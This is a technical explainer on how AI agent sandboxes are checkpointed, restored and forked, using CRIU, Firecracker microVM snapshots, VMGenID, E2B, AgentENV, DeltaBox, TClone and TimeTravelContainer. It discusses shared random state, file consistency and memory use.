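Lazy restore postpones loading memory pages, so each first use of a page is slower. But a branch that runs one short command before the harness discards it may never need most of its pages. CRIU supports lazy restore only for private memory that isn't backed by a file, and pages that several processes shared through copy-on-write become separate copies. A server with many worker processes could therefore use more memory after a lazy restore than before the dump.

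### What CRIU refuses to save

CRIU either saves the state described so far or can find it again during a restore. With other state, it either stops with an error or assumes the state will already be in place.

| How CRIU treats the state | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saves it | Memory, registers, process IDs, timers, data in pipes | The process continues from the saved point |
| Saves or disconnects it if the user sets an option | Established TCP connections, file locks, sockets and terminals with one end outside the dump | The dump fails without the option |
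| Refuses | Most hardware devices, processes under a debugger, unusual socket types | The dump fails |
| Assumes it is unchanged | Contents of ordinary files, unmodified pages of mapped files | The restore may succeed with the wrong data |

CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* includes devices, because a program may have loaded state into the hardware and CRIU has no general way to read it back. Simple virtual devices such as `/dev/null` are exceptions. CRIU also can't dump a process running under `gdb` or `strace`, because ptrace allows only one debugger at a time. If an agent leaves a debugger attached to the web server, CRIU can't save the sandbox. Graphical programs connected to an ordinary display server can't be saved either, because the display server keeps part of their state.

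A GPU is a device in this sense, so CRIU needs another tool to handle programs that use one. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* describes an experimental system that combines CRIU with NVIDIA's `cuda-checkpoint`. The system saves a GPU program after its slow initialisation, so later copies start in seconds instead of minutes. The component that runs CRIU needs privileged access to the host. According to NVIDIA's *snapshot agent* page, `cuda-checkpoint` isn't available for ARM processors.

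File locks stop two programs from changing a file at the same time. By default, CRIU won't dump a process that holds one, because it can't detect whether a program outside the dump relies on the same lock. The user can override this with the `--file-locks` option, but it is safe only if the dump includes every program that uses the lock. This is easiest to guarantee in a closed container.

Unix sockets, which connect two processes on the same machine, cause a similar problem when only one of the processes is in the dump. The user can allow CRIU to break the connection, but then something has to reconnect it after the restore. An agent's shell is often connected to a process outside the dump, because the harness sends it commands through a pipe or terminal. CRIU's manual describes options for attaching a restored process to a new pipe or terminal, which the harness has to supply.

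Restoring on a different machine can also fail because CRIU checks by default that the new processor supports the floating-point features and instructions the saved programs may use. A harness that moves sandboxes off spot machines therefore needs replacements with compatible processors.

All of these failures produce an error, so the harness can fall back on another method or keep the sandbox running. However, a wrong assumption about a file may not produce an error.

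### When a file changes between dump and restore

Suppose the agent starts a shell loop in the background that reads names from `/workspace/jobs.txt` and processes them one at a time. The file has four lines: `pear`, `plum`, `kiwi` and `figs`. Each line is five bytes including the line break, so the file is 20 bytes long.

The harness dumps the loop after it has processed `pear` and `plum`. The image contains the file's path, the read-only mode and position 10, where `kiwi` begins. After the dump, the agent sorts the file alphabetically, so the order becomes `figs`, `kiwi`, `pear`, `plum`. The length is still 20 bytes.

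When the harness restores the loop without restoring the file, CRIU opens the same path and moves to position 10, where `pear` now begins. The loop processes `pear` and `plum` a second time, never processes `kiwi` or `figs`, and exits normally at the end of the file.

CRIU checks whether files have changed since the dump. In `filesize` mode, it compares only their lengths, so it would detect a file with an added line but not one whose lines were only sorted. The default mode compares build IDs, identifiers that compilers can embed in programs and libraries. CRIU doesn't save the unmodified pages of those files, so without this check, a restored process could combine old data with new code if the agent upgraded a library after the dump. Text files have no build IDs. For these, the manual lists a fallback, `chksm-first`, but doesn't explain how much of the file it covers.

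By contrast, DMTCP, an older checkpointing tool that loads its own library into a program at launch, can save file contents along with the process. According to *Here’s some bit of background on DMTCP file handling* (2017), DMTCP compares the saved contents with the current file at restart and stops if they differ, to avoid overwriting a user's work. If DMTCP had saved `jobs.txt`, the restart would fail instead of repeating two jobs and skipping two others.

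CRIU itself makes one exception, for files that a program has deleted but still uses through an open descriptor, as some programs do with temporary files. Such a file has no path to reopen, so CRIU copies its contents into the images, as CRIU's *Invisible files* explains. By default it does this only for files up to 1 MB.

### Why a dump normally kills the processes

If the processes die at the moment of the dump, they can't change their files or connections afterwards. An agent harness, though, usually saves a state in case it's needed later and lets the agent continue working. CRIU's `--leave-running` option allows this, but the manual calls it "pretty dangerous".

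CRIU's *Advanced usage* sets two conditions for leaving programs running after a dump. First, they must have no established TCP connections, because a connection's state in the kernel changes after the dump and the restore then fails. Second, the user must snapshot the filesystem right after the dump and restore that snapshot before restoring the processes. Otherwise, if a program deletes one of its open files after the dump, for example, the restore fails because CRIU can't find the path.

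The filesystem snapshot should capture the same moment as the saved memory, because the data a process holds in memory can depend on what is in its files. Suppose the sandbox runs a database that keeps recently used records in memory and writes them to disk from time to time. If the harness saves the memory, lets the database run for another second and then saves the files, the files may contain transactions that are missing from the saved memory. Even if both saves are accurate, restoring them together would put the sandbox in a state it was never in, and the database could then overwrite newer records with older ones.

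Planarian avoids this by freezing the whole container while it saves the processes with CRIU and then the files with a ZFS snapshot. If either save fails, Planarian doesn't offer the result as a restore point. To roll back, it stops the container, restores the files and then uses CRIU to restore the processes, so that no program runs with the wrong files.

Much of the work of taking a snapshot after every command can happen while the language model is choosing its next action. Guo and colleagues tested this on nine system-administration tasks from Terminal-Bench by replaying recorded commands with a snapshot after each one. The tasks took 1% longer with Planarian than without snapshots, and 20% longer with a version that always made full copies. The longer the model takes to respond, the more of this work a harness can do without delaying the task.

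### CRIU in agent sandboxes

Several sandbox tools also save processes and files together. *checkpoint-lite* (2025), from the DAPLab research group at Columbia University, combines CRIU with OverlayFS and leaves out the rest of the container software. NVIDIA's system restores the processes and GPU state and applies the saved file changes to a new container.

*NitroBox*, a 2026 paper on a sandbox for reinforcement learning, treats CRIU as an optional extra and mainly aims to make ordinary resets fast. NitroBox runs without Docker's central background service and shares files through copy-on-write, which makes creating a sandbox 10.6 times as fast as with Docker and resetting one 24.6 times as fast. In a training run with a 32-billion-parameter coding model and GRPO, replacing Docker with NitroBox cut the total time from 40.6 to 28.4 hours, with the same pass rate. That gain comes from faster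 sandbox handling and doesn't measure what process checkpoints contribute.

The checkpoints let a training system branch in mid-trajectory. For example, after an agent has spent twenty turns setting up a service and a test session, the system can compare several next steps by starting each branch from a CRIU checkpoint, with the service already running and its data in memory.

*Lightweight Linux namespace sandbox with persistent shell and instant reset*, the documentation for the NitroBox package, describes both methods. `snapshot` saves only files and works without root (administrator) access. A separate `CheckpointManager` uses CRIU to save memory, registers, open descriptors and the working directory, and it needs root. CRIU can run with fewer privileges on recent kernels, but with many limitations, according to its manual. On a training cluster where users don't have root access, this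 requirement may rule out `CheckpointManager` regardless of its speed.

In the documentation's example, the harness writes a file, saves a checkpoint while the sandbox keeps running, deletes everything in the workspace and restores, which brings the file back. CRIU alone would have saved at most the file's path, so the checkpoint must include the files too. Documentation for an earlier nitrobox release also mentions a time namespace, which lets the sandbox have its own offset for clocks such as the time since boot. This prevents a restored program that measures a timeout with such a clock from seeing a sudden jump.

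Some systems avoid process checkpoints by restricting what an agent may leave running. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that shuts down idle sandboxes to free memory and later rebuilds them from a base image and saved directories. It does this only between actions, and only if every action runs as a new process that has completely finished. The next action can't depend on a background server, an open socket, an interactive shell or data in a running interpreter. If an agent breaks these rules, the system keeps the sandbox in memory. In the running example, the web server and the shell that holds `PORT` would both break them.

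## How do virtual machine snapshots work, and what do their clones share?

A virtual machine snapshot saves the web server and the shell that holds `PORT` without restricting what an agent may leave running. It copies the memory of the whole guest (the operating system and programs inside the virtual machine), including the kernel's records about those programs. Because the virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs the guest, only has to copy bytes, it can save state that CRIU rejects, such as a web server with a debugger attached.

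Firecracker is an open-source monitor for microVMs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses it for Lambda, a service that runs customers' functions on demand, and several agent platforms have adopted it, including DeepSeek's DSec. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) explains why snapshots are useful for Lambda. Booting a minimal Linux guest takes about 200 milliseconds, but loading and initialising a customer's code can take up to 60 seconds. Restoring a guest from a snapshot taken after these steps took as little as 4 milliseconds.

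### Two files and a disk

According to Firecracker's snapshot guide, the monitor writes two files. The memory file holds the guest's entire memory. The state file holds the state of the virtual processors and of the emulated devices, such as the network card. The guest's disk is a third part, which Firecracker doesn't copy. A complete save therefore takes four steps:

1. The harness pauses the microVM, which stops its virtual processors.
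2. Firecracker writes the memory file and the state file.
3. The harness copies the disk.
4. The harness resumes the microVM or shuts it down.

The third step has to happen during the same pause because the guest kernel keeps part of the filesystem's bookkeeping in memory. Suppose the kernel lists block 5,000 of the disk as free at the pause. The harness then resumes the guest before copying the disk, and the agent writes a log file to block 5,000 before the copy is made. After a restore, the log is on the disk, but the kernel's memory still lists the block as free. The kernel may then give the block to the next new file, which would overwrite part of the log.

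A matching pair also preserves writes that haven't reached the disk, because the restored kernel still has the dirty pages in memory and writes them out later. The harness can keep the pause short by using copy-on-write for the disk, with a reflink or a layered virtual disk.

### Loading memory on first use

Firecracker restores a guest by mapping the memory file, so that each address in guest memory corresponds to a position in the file. The guest can then start before the whole file has been read. When the guest first reads a page, the host kernel loads it from the file, or uses the copy in the host's cache if another clone has already read it. When the guest writes to a page, the host kernel gives it a private copy and leaves the file unchanged. Ten clones of a 4 GiB guest that each write to 200 MiB need at most about 6 GiB in total, instead of 40 GiB.

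A snapshot's memory file has to stay in place, unmodified, for as long as any clone is running. Editing it would corrupt the clones' memory. A harness that keeps many branches can therefore delete an old snapshot only after every guest that started from it has stopped. Firecracker can also hand page loading to a separate program through userfaultfd, as CRIU does for a lazy restore.

The mapping works because the file has the same layout as the guest's memory, but this wastes space on pages that contain only zeros. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on storing microVM snapshots in pooled memory, explains that a compact file without those pages no longer lines up with guest addresses. The monitor therefore can't simply map the file and has to put each page in place by other means.

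### Full and diff snapshots

A full snapshot writes all of the guest's memory. If a sandbox with 2 GiB of memory has only run a ten-line script, Firecracker still writes 2 GiB, because it copies the guest kernel, cached files and unused pages along with the script. The snapshot must include the kernel because the kernel holds the records that define the script's process.

A diff snapshot contains a complete state file but only the memory pages that the guest has changed since the previous snapshot. Firecracker finds those pages by using KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, to track writes. Tracking takes processor time, and the harness has to request it in advance. The harness can also request tracking when it loads a snapshot, so the first save after a rollback can be a diff, which unmodified CRIU doesn't allow.

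A guest can't start from a diff alone. Suppose the harness takes a full snapshot at the start and a diff after each of the first two turns. To return to the end of turn 2, it copies the first diff over the full memory file, then the second, and starts the guest with the state file and disk from turn 2. This overwrites the original memory file, so a search that may also go back to the start has to merge into a copy.

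### Two branches with the same random numbers

Clones begin with identical memory, but some programs rely on unique values. Firecracker's guide lists identifiers, random numbers and their seeds, and cryptographic tokens. Its developers consider a snapshot secure if the original guest stops after the save and only one guest ever continues from it, a condition that a harness breaks whenever it branches a trajectory.

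Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which stores a number, its state, and computes each new value from the last. A toy generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 15 might use the rule

xₙ₊₁ = (5xₙ + 3) mod 16

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. Suppose the agent has tried to fix the bug in the web application and has started a test program that picks its inputs with this generator. The harness takes a snapshot when the state is 7 and starts branches A and B from it. Both compute 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves 6, and then get 1 and 8.

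Suppose also that the fix still fails on four of the sixteen inputs: 3, 4, 11 and 14. If each test run draws three numbers, both runs pass, and the harness counts two successes. A fourth draw would have produced 11 and exposed the fault. With independent draws, one run would have a (12/16)³, or 42%, chance of missing the fault, and two runs would have an 18% chance of both missing it. Clones with the same generator state either all find the fault or all miss it, so the chance of missing it stays at 42% even with a hundred branches.

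Branches seldom stay identical for long, because the language model usually samples its replies outside the sandbox and may choose different commands for each branch. But different commands don't create new randomness inside the test program. If branch B draws one extra number before the test, it only moves one place along the same sequence, so it tests the numbers 1, 8 and 11.

Duplicate values can also cause trouble outside the sandbox. Brooker and colleagues mention services that accept a random token with each request to avoid carrying out the same request twice. If two branches send different orders with the same token, the service may treat the second as a repeat and ignore it. Programs also add random delays before retrying failed requests so that they don't all hit an overloaded server at once, but clones may pick the same delays. Encryption is the most serious case, because some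 widely used methods, such as AES-GCM, lose their protection if a program encrypts two different messages with the same key and starting value.

### What VMGenID repairs

A guest can't tell from its own memory that someone has cloned it. The Virtual Machine Generation ID, or VMGenID, gives it that information from outside. Microsoft introduced the idea in 2012 for its own virtual machines, and UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies how it works:

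1. After a restore, the monitor places a new random 128-bit number at an agreed location in memory.
2. It notifies the guest kernel.
3. The kernel reads the number and can take protective measures, such as reseeding its random generator.

Linux has done this reseeding since version 5.18, according to Firecracker's changelog. Programs that ask the kernel for random bytes after the reseeding get different ones in each clone, but a random number generator inside a program keeps its old state, so branches A and B in the example above would still both test 6, 1 and 8. Chalios and Graf (2022) pointed out this gap in *#snapsafe*, a conference talk on virtual machine clones. Zeroboot, an open-source sandbox that forks virtual machines, lists it as a known limitation. Zeroboot reseeds the kernel in every fork, but the Python library numpy and the encryption library OpenSSL need separate reseeding.

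| What the clones share | After the VMGenID notification | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel's random generator | Different in each clone | Nothing, with Linux 5.18 or later |
| Generators inside programs | Unchanged | Reseeding in each program |
| Identifiers, keys and login tokens | Unchanged | New values or a new login |
| Network address | Unchanged | A separate network for each clone |
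| Connections to other machines | Unchanged in memory, often dead in practice | Reconnection |
| The time on the clock | Unchanged | A correction inside the guest |

Clones can keep the same network address if the host puts each one in its own network namespace, a separate set of network interfaces and addresses. As with CRIU, at most one clone can continue an outside connection. Firecracker doesn't guarantee that connections survive even when only one guest resumes.

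A restored guest's clock continues from the moment of the snapshot. If the harness saves the sandbox at 10:00 and restores it at 14:30, programs inside still read 10:00. They treat a login token that expired at 11:00 as valid until the issue tracker rejects it. Correcting the clock moves it forward four and a half hours at once, so a test that uses it to enforce a ten-minute limit could report a timeout after running for a few seconds.

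VMGenID signals that a guest has been copied and, by design, does not signal clock disruptions. Moving a running guest to another host can disturb its clock, but the identifier stays the same because there is still only one copy. The identifier does change when a guest is forked on one host, since this creates a second copy, even though the clock is undisturbed. The UAPI Group assigns clock disruptions to a separate device, VMClock. Chalios later documented Firecracker's support for VMClock and pointed to the patches that snapshot safety requires.

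### Reaching the generators inside programs

Brooker and colleagues based one remedy, the proposed `MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND` option, on an older Linux feature for `fork`. Since 2017, a program has been able to mark memory pages for the kernel to fill with zeros in the child process. A random number generator can keep a nonzero marker in such a page and check it before every draw. If the marker is zero, the generator fetches a new seed from the kernel. The proposed option would zero marked pages when a virtual machine suspends before a snapshot. It could also erase passwords and keys, which the snapshot would otherwise copy from memory to storage.

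Their other remedy, SysGenID, is a counter that the kernel increases after a restore. Programs can check it before drawing a random number, or wait for it to change and then acknowledge the new value. The kernel counts the programs that haven't acknowledged it yet, so a harness could delay the agent's next command until they all have.

Reseeding is fast, and fetching 32 random bytes from the kernel took 11 microseconds in their tests. But every library with its own generator has to adopt one of these mechanisms, and an agent may install libraries that haven't.

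Neither mechanism protects a value that a program has already generated but not yet used. If the web server generates a session ID just before the snapshot and sends it just after, every clone sends the same ID. Brooker and colleagues conclude that something outside the program has to prevent side effects until reseeding is complete. Lambda can do this because it tracks every request to a guest. An agent harness pauses naturally between turns, but a background server may be handling a request at any time.

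Brooker and colleagues wrote that they had contributed both mechanisms to Linux, but their conclusion mentions only one as part of the main kernel. A year later, Chalios and Graf were still looking for a way to notify applications of a restore, because VMGenID notified only the kernel. They proposed another counter that programs could read, and experimented with systemd, which manages services on many Linux systems, so that services could prepare for a snapshot and clean up after a restore.

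AWS's guidance still leaves much of this to the application. *Working with snapshots*, written for its Lambda MicroVMs product, advises developers to create identifiers, secrets and random values after a clone starts, not while building the image that all clones share. If the program has already created some, it should replace them in the `/run` hook, which runs when the clone starts. Developers should also check that their cryptographic library gets its randomness from the kernel, use a version of OpenSSL that AWS has patched for snapshots, and reopen broken connections.

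An agent harness can follow the same pattern by running a script after each restore to correct the clock and log in again with a new token. It has less control over programs that the agent wrote and left running. Restarting such a program may give it a fresh seed, but the program loses its in-memory state, and keeping that state may have been the reason for saving the memory.

### Saved desktops in OSWorld

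OSWorld is a benchmark in which agents use browsers, office software and other desktop programs. Before a task, its harness reverts a virtual machine to a snapshot of a desktop, then applies the task's own setup, such as opening a particular document. Starting a desktop from scratch for each task would be slow. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026), which uses OSWorld to test a sandbox system, reports about 40 processes in an environment with the Chrome browser.

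Restoring the same memory snapshot repeatedly duplicates random state, just as running several clones at once does. Repeated trials of a task may therefore need new seeds even if only one virtual machine runs at a time.

*CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps one set of programs running instead of starting a separate desktop for each attempt. Each attempt gets a private "state capsule" with its own files, databases and browser profile, and a reset swaps in a clean capsule without restarting the programs. This saves memory and startup time, but unlike a virtual machine snapshot, it requires someone to identify every piece of state that a task can change.

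They compared the system with OSWorld's conventional Docker-based setup, using the same models, prompts and scoring. GPT-5.6-Terra's success rate rose from 67.3% to 70.6%, and Muse-Glimmer-30B's rose from 24.4% to 34.4%. Yan and colleagues describe the results as comparable or improved, but a new reset method should ideally leave scores unchanged. Unless the ten-point difference is due to chance, scores from the two setups aren't interchangeable.

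### Forks in E2B and AgentENV

E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, offers snapshots as a service. Its *Sandbox forking* describes a single call that pauses a running sandbox, saves its files and memory, resumes it and starts up to 100 copies. E2B takes only one snapshot, however many copies the harness requests. If some copies fail to start, the harness still gets the others.

The original sandbox keeps its ID and continues after the pause, but it loses its active connections, including any terminal and command streams a harness is using to control it. The harness has to reconnect before sending another command. The pause grows with the amount of disk data changed since the last snapshot, so forking right after a large installation takes longer than forking after a few small edits.

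E2B can also save only the disk. According to E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots*, the sandbox then reboots on resume, so running processes are lost, as with `docker commit`. Rebooting also lets programs reseed their random number generators, but identifiers and tokens stored in files stay the same.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, trains its agents with AgentENV, which it built with the open-source group kvcache-ai. Moonshot first tried ordinary containers, but agents that mounted disks or ran their own containers caused kernel panics and deadlocks, according to AI Engineering's *Kimi K3 Technical Report Clearly explained*. Containers share the host's kernel, so a panic takes down every sandbox on the machine. In a Firecracker virtual machine, an agent that crashes its kernel normally crashes only its own guest.

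According to the project's own description, kvcache-ai's *AgentENV* starts or resumes a sandbox from a snapshot in under 50 milliseconds and pauses one in under 100 milliseconds. An incremental snapshot of memory and files also takes under 100 milliseconds, even after heavy disk changes, which lengthen the pause in E2B. AgentENV uses OverlayBD for its layered disks, as DSec does. An article on gmagazine puts the limit at 16 forks of one sandbox, all on the same machine. AgentENV accepts the same client code as E2B, so a harness can move between the two, but a harness that starts 100 forks in a single call may need changes.

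Each AgentENV fork runs its own guest kernel. Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues compared AgentENV with their own system, which forks containers. With 16 forks of one OSWorld environment, AgentENV used 12.3 GB of memory and the container system used 10.0 GB. Both systems share unchanged memory between forks, but each AgentENV guest kernel keeps its own page tables and other records, and the host needs a second set of page tables to map guest memory to host memory.

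The guest kernel also slows down busy sandboxes. In a container, the host's kernel can run any process on any free processor. In a microVM, the guest kernel assigns processes to virtual processors, and the host assigns those to real ones, so a process may wait for its guest's virtual processors while other processors in the machine are idle. When Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues replayed the same recorded OSWorld attempts on both systems, AgentENV took 1.2 times as long.

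DeepSeek therefore runs most software engineering tasks in DSec in containers, and uses microVMs for security tasks and computer use. Huang and colleagues report that one machine holds up to 3,200 containers but only 800 microVMs.

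## How can a running sandbox be forked in milliseconds?

To fork a microVM, a harness pauses the guest, saves what has changed and starts another guest with its own kernel. Little of this work comes from the agent's changes, because a single step alters only a small part of memory and almost none of the files. When Dong and colleagues restored an agent in E2B, 61% of the time was spent waiting for the agent to respond after its virtual machine resumed. Live forking avoids this wait by copying processes while the sandbox's kernel keeps running. The copies share memory through copy-on-write, as they do with Linux's `fork`.

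### What `fork` copies and what it loses

`fork` copies a process's page table but not the pages. On common 64-bit processors, each entry in the table is 8 bytes, so the kernel copies about 2 MiB for a server with 1 GiB of memory. The kernel marks the entries read-only in both processes, so that the first write to a page causes a page fault and the kernel can copy that page.

Larger processes have larger page tables and take longer to fork. *A fork() in the road* (Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues, 2019), a critique of fork, cites delays of up to 100 milliseconds in the Chrome browser. It also describes a risk of running out of memory, which grows with the number of children. If 32 children of a 1 GiB process each rewrote all their memory, they would need 32 GiB more. By default, Linux allows the forks without reserving that memory, and if memory later runs out, the kernel kills processes to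 free some.

Many programs have several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share the process's memory. According to the Linux manual, the child gets only one thread, a copy of the one that called `fork`. Leaving out the other threads can make the child hang. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a thread that holds a lock on the memory allocator while another thread forks. The child inherits the lock but not the thread that would release it, so it waits forever the next time it tries to allocate memory. Copying every thread would cause a different problem. If a thread were halfway through sending an order, both copies might finish sending it.

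A sandbox usually contains several processes, and forking them one at a time breaks the relations between them, because each copy becomes a child of its own original (Huang, Asch and colleagues, *TClone*, 2026). In the running example, the shell is the web server's parent. After such a fork, the new web server would be a child of the old server, so the new shell couldn't manage it as a background job.

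### How DeltaBox switches files

DeltaBox, built by Dong and colleagues, runs inside a Firecracker microVM alongside the agent's worker process. All branches of a task stay in the same virtual machine. DeltaBox combines DeltaFS, a modified filesystem, with DeltaCR, a mechanism for copying processes.

DeltaFS can replace its stack of layers while programs keep running, which ordinary OverlayFS cannot do. At a checkpoint, it makes the current writable layer read-only and puts an empty one on top. To roll back, it assembles the layers of the chosen checkpoint and adds an empty writable layer. The switch takes 0.19 milliseconds on average during a rollback, regardless of the checkpoint's age.

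A checkpoint adds a layer only if files have changed since the previous checkpoint. In the searches that Dong and colleagues ran, no branch was more than 15 steps deep, far below the 500 layers that OverlayFS supports in their setup.

Files that are already open when DeltaFS freezes a layer need separate treatment. Suppose the worker has `debug.log` in that layer open for writing. If it kept writing through its old file descriptor, it would change the saved version. DeltaFS therefore numbers each stack and records, for each file, the number of the stack in which the kernel last looked it up. When the worker next writes to the log, the log's recorded number doesn't match the current stack's, so DeltaFS copies the log to the new writable layer and redirects the descriptor to the copy.

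After a rollback, a file descriptor refers to the restored version of its file if that file existed at the checkpoint. If the agent created the file after the checkpoint, a program that still has it open can keep using an unnamed copy, which doesn't appear in the directory.

### Template processes

DeltaCR saves a process by forking it and immediately freezing the child. The frozen child, called a template, keeps the memory as it was at the checkpoint while the original process continues. To restore the checkpoint, DeltaCR forks the template and lets the new child run. The template stays frozen, so a search can return to it many times.

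CRIU also writes an incremental image of each template in the background. DeltaBox restores from this image if it has removed the template to free memory or if a crash has destroyed the template. Restoring from the image took 9.29 milliseconds on average, compared with 1.86 milliseconds from a template.

Templates work only if the worker has a single thread when it forks, and Python programs that call language models usually have extra threads for their network connections. DeltaBox moves those connections into a separate process, the network proxy, and the worker exchanges short messages with it through named pipes. DeltaBox neither forks the proxy nor includes it in the CRIU image, so a reply from the model can arrive during a checkpoint. The proxy holds the reply until the worker is ready, and a restored worker inherits the pipes, so it doesn't need to reconnect. The proxy can't undo changes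 a request made on another machine.

If other threads or child processes are still alive at a checkpoint, DeltaBox creates no template and relies on the CRIU image, which includes the whole process tree. This happens in the running example because the web server is still active in the background. Restoring a tree with a web server and perhaps a database may take longer than the 9.29 milliseconds that Dong and colleagues measured for their search agent. Their fastest results therefore apply to agents whose commands finish before the turn ends.

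File positions are another weak point of templates, because parent and child share them after a `fork`. If a worker has read 10 bytes of `jobs.txt` at the checkpoint and then reads to the end, the template's position also moves to the end. A child later forked from that template would start at the end of the file instead of at byte 10, unless the position was saved separately. Workers that close their files after each action avoid this problem.

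Children of one template also start with the same state in any random number generator inside the program, as microVM clones do. But DeltaCR uses a real `fork`, so the kernel can zero marked pages in the child, and libraries that rely on this fetch a new seed. The kernel's own generator doesn't need reseeding because all branches share one running kernel.

### A checkpoint, a rollback and a fork

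Suppose the agent edits `views.py` in turn 4 and leaves nothing running in the background. A coordinator called StateManager ensures that DeltaBox saves memory and files from the same moment:

1. The worker finishes its action and waits for the next command, so no file is half-written.
2. The worker forks, and DeltaCR keeps the frozen child as template 4.
3. DeltaFS freezes the writable layer, which contains the new `views.py`, and adds an empty one.
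4. CRIU starts writing its image in the background.
5. StateManager registers the template, the layers and the image together as checkpoint 4.

A search can't select the checkpoint until step 5, so a crash partway through can't leave the search with a half-saved state. Checkpointing takes 10.83 milliseconds on average, and the fork accounts for most of that time. In Dong and colleagues' tests, it didn't delay the agent because the language model was still generating its next reply.

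In turns 5 and 6, the agent rewrites the database code and breaks several tests, so the harness goes back to checkpoint 4:

1. DeltaBox kills the current worker.
2. DeltaFS switches to the layers of checkpoint 4, while DeltaCR forks template 4.
3. Once both have finished, StateManager sends the new worker its next command.

The worker continues from the instruction after the checkpoint, with the files and memory of turn 4.

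A training system might instead need eight continuations from checkpoint 4. DeltaBox prepares eight mounts, which share the frozen layers but each have their own writable layer. It then unfreezes the template once, forks eight children from it and freezes it again. With up to 64 children, each one took between 0.55 and 5.1 milliseconds to create.

DeltaBox also uses checkpoint and rollback to run tests without keeping their side effects. A test suite may leave caches and temporary files that influence later steps, so DeltaBox checkpoints the sandbox before the tests, records the result and then rolls back to the checkpoint.

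### Keeping old templates

A search may return to any earlier step, so DeltaBox must keep many templates. A template uses little extra memory at first, but each time the worker changes a shared page, the template keeps the old version. With no limit on templates, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints.

DeltaBox can limit the number of templates and remove those the search hasn't used recently, because their CRIU images remain available. It also deletes checkpoints the search can no longer select, unless a later incremental image depends on them.

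An optional setting in DeltaBox saves more memory by not copying processes after read-only commands such as `grep` and `cat`. Such commands accounted for 77% of checkpoints in one of Dong and colleagues' tests. To return to one of these steps, DeltaBox restores the last full checkpoint and reruns the read-only commands that followed it. It uses a fixed list to decide which commands are read-only. For example, `sed` counts as read-only unless it is run with the option that edits files in place. If the list misclassifies a command, DeltaFS still saves any files the command changed.

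### What DeltaBox's branches share

DeltaBox gives each branch its own process and its own view of the task repository. All branches share the guest kernel, the network proxy and any files outside the repository, and a checkpoint includes none of these.

In the running example, if the installed package is outside the repository that DeltaFS manages, it stays after a rollback and other branches can import it. One branch could then pass its tests only because another had installed the package. A harness could avoid this by keeping the Python environment inside the managed directory or by making the system directories read-only.

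Branches that share a kernel can also interfere with each other. If two branches start a web server on port 8080, the second will presumably fail unless the harness gives each branch its own network. A kernel crash ends every branch in the virtual machine. The microVM still isolates the group from the host and from other tasks, but AgentENV and E2B isolate each branch in this way.

TClone separates branches more fully by putting each in its own container. It uses a modified version of CRIU to briefly freeze the original container, record its process tree and rebuild the tree in a new container. A kernel module then copies the page-table entries from each original process to its counterpart, so the two share memory even though neither is the other's parent. Each container has its own network and process numbering, so two branches can both use port 8080 and keep the original process IDs.

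TClone doesn't share display buffers, because programs rewrite them constantly and would soon need separate copies anyway. In Huang, Asch and colleagues' tests with desktop agents, it forked containers up to 3.4 times as fast as CRIU. However, the kernel module requires control over the machine, which users of shared clusters often don't have.

### How TimeTravelContainer forks without root access

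*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA that needs no root access, modified kernel or hardware virtualization. The system builds on gVisor, an open-source sandbox with a userspace kernel. Its kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux, including processes, memory management, filesystems and networking.

When a program in the sandbox requests its process ID, the Sentry intercepts the request, looks up the ID in its own table and returns it. The host's kernel has no record of a process with that ID. gVisor's *Platform Guide* explains that the default interception method, Systrap, makes the host kernel send a signal to the thread that made the request, and the signal passes control to the Sentry. Systrap also works inside a virtual machine. Another method uses hardware virtualization and is usually faster on a physical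 machine.

CRIU has to collect a container's state from the host's kernel piece by piece, but TimeTravelContainer finds most of it in the Sentry's own memory. A fork proceeds as follows:

1. TimeTravelContainer gives the new branch its own copy of the Sentry's records, including processes, threads, open files and network connections inside the container.
2. It marks all of the container's memory pages as copy-on-write.
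3. When a branch first writes to a page, TimeTravelContainer gives it a private 4 KiB copy.
4. When a branch first writes to a file, it gets a private copy of that file, through a reflink if the host's filesystem supports it.

The program in the container needs no changes and can have many threads and processes. TimeTravelContainer can also start a branch on another machine and fetch memory in 1 MiB pieces as the branch needs it.

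An idle branch can stay paused in memory or move to disk. If it moves to disk, TimeTravelContainer writes only the branch's unshared pages and keeps the shared ones in memory for the other branches. When the branch resumes, it shares those pages again, which preserves the memory savings from copy-on-write.

GPUs and other devices need special treatment, as they do with CRIU. TimeTravelContainer lets developers define how a fork handles a particular device, and it includes support for NVIDIA's CUDA software on Linux.

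gVisor has its own checkpoints, which save a container to files instead of forking it live. According to gVisor's checkpoint guide, a program can wait for such a checkpoint and then find out whether it is the original or a restored copy. A copy can use that information to choose new random seeds and identifiers.

### Forking chip-design software

Guo, Zhang and colleagues tested TimeTravelContainer with chip-design programs, which can hold many gigabytes of data that rarely changes. In MAGE, a language model uses the commercial program Cadence Innovus to decide where to place a chip's large components. The usual way to copy an Innovus session is to save it to a file, start the program again and load the file.

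For a design called Ariane133, this took 86.5 seconds, while a fork took 1.03 seconds, an 84.1-fold speed-up. For BlackParrot, a larger design, the time fell from 185.7 to 3.01 seconds. DeltaBox forks in milliseconds, but with much smaller processes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues write that fork time depends mostly on copying records and hardly on the amount of memory. However, BlackParrot, with 8.8 GB of memory, took almost three times as long to fork as Ariane133, with 5.0 GB.

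They also compared the memory that several branches used with the memory that separately loaded copies needed:

| Design | Branches | Memory saved right after the fork | Memory saved after checks and three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane133 | 2 | 37% | 31% |
| Ariane133 | 6 | 70% | 56% |
| BlackParrot | 2 | 38% | 24% |
| BlackParrot | 6 | 72% | 34% |

Guo, Zhang and colleagues summarise the reduction as 31–72%, which leaves out the 24% for two BlackParrot branches. The 72% is for branches that haven't done any work yet. Six BlackParrot branches needed 14.0 GB of memory right after the fork and 40.9 GB after the edits, so a harness that filled a machine's memory with new forks would soon run out.

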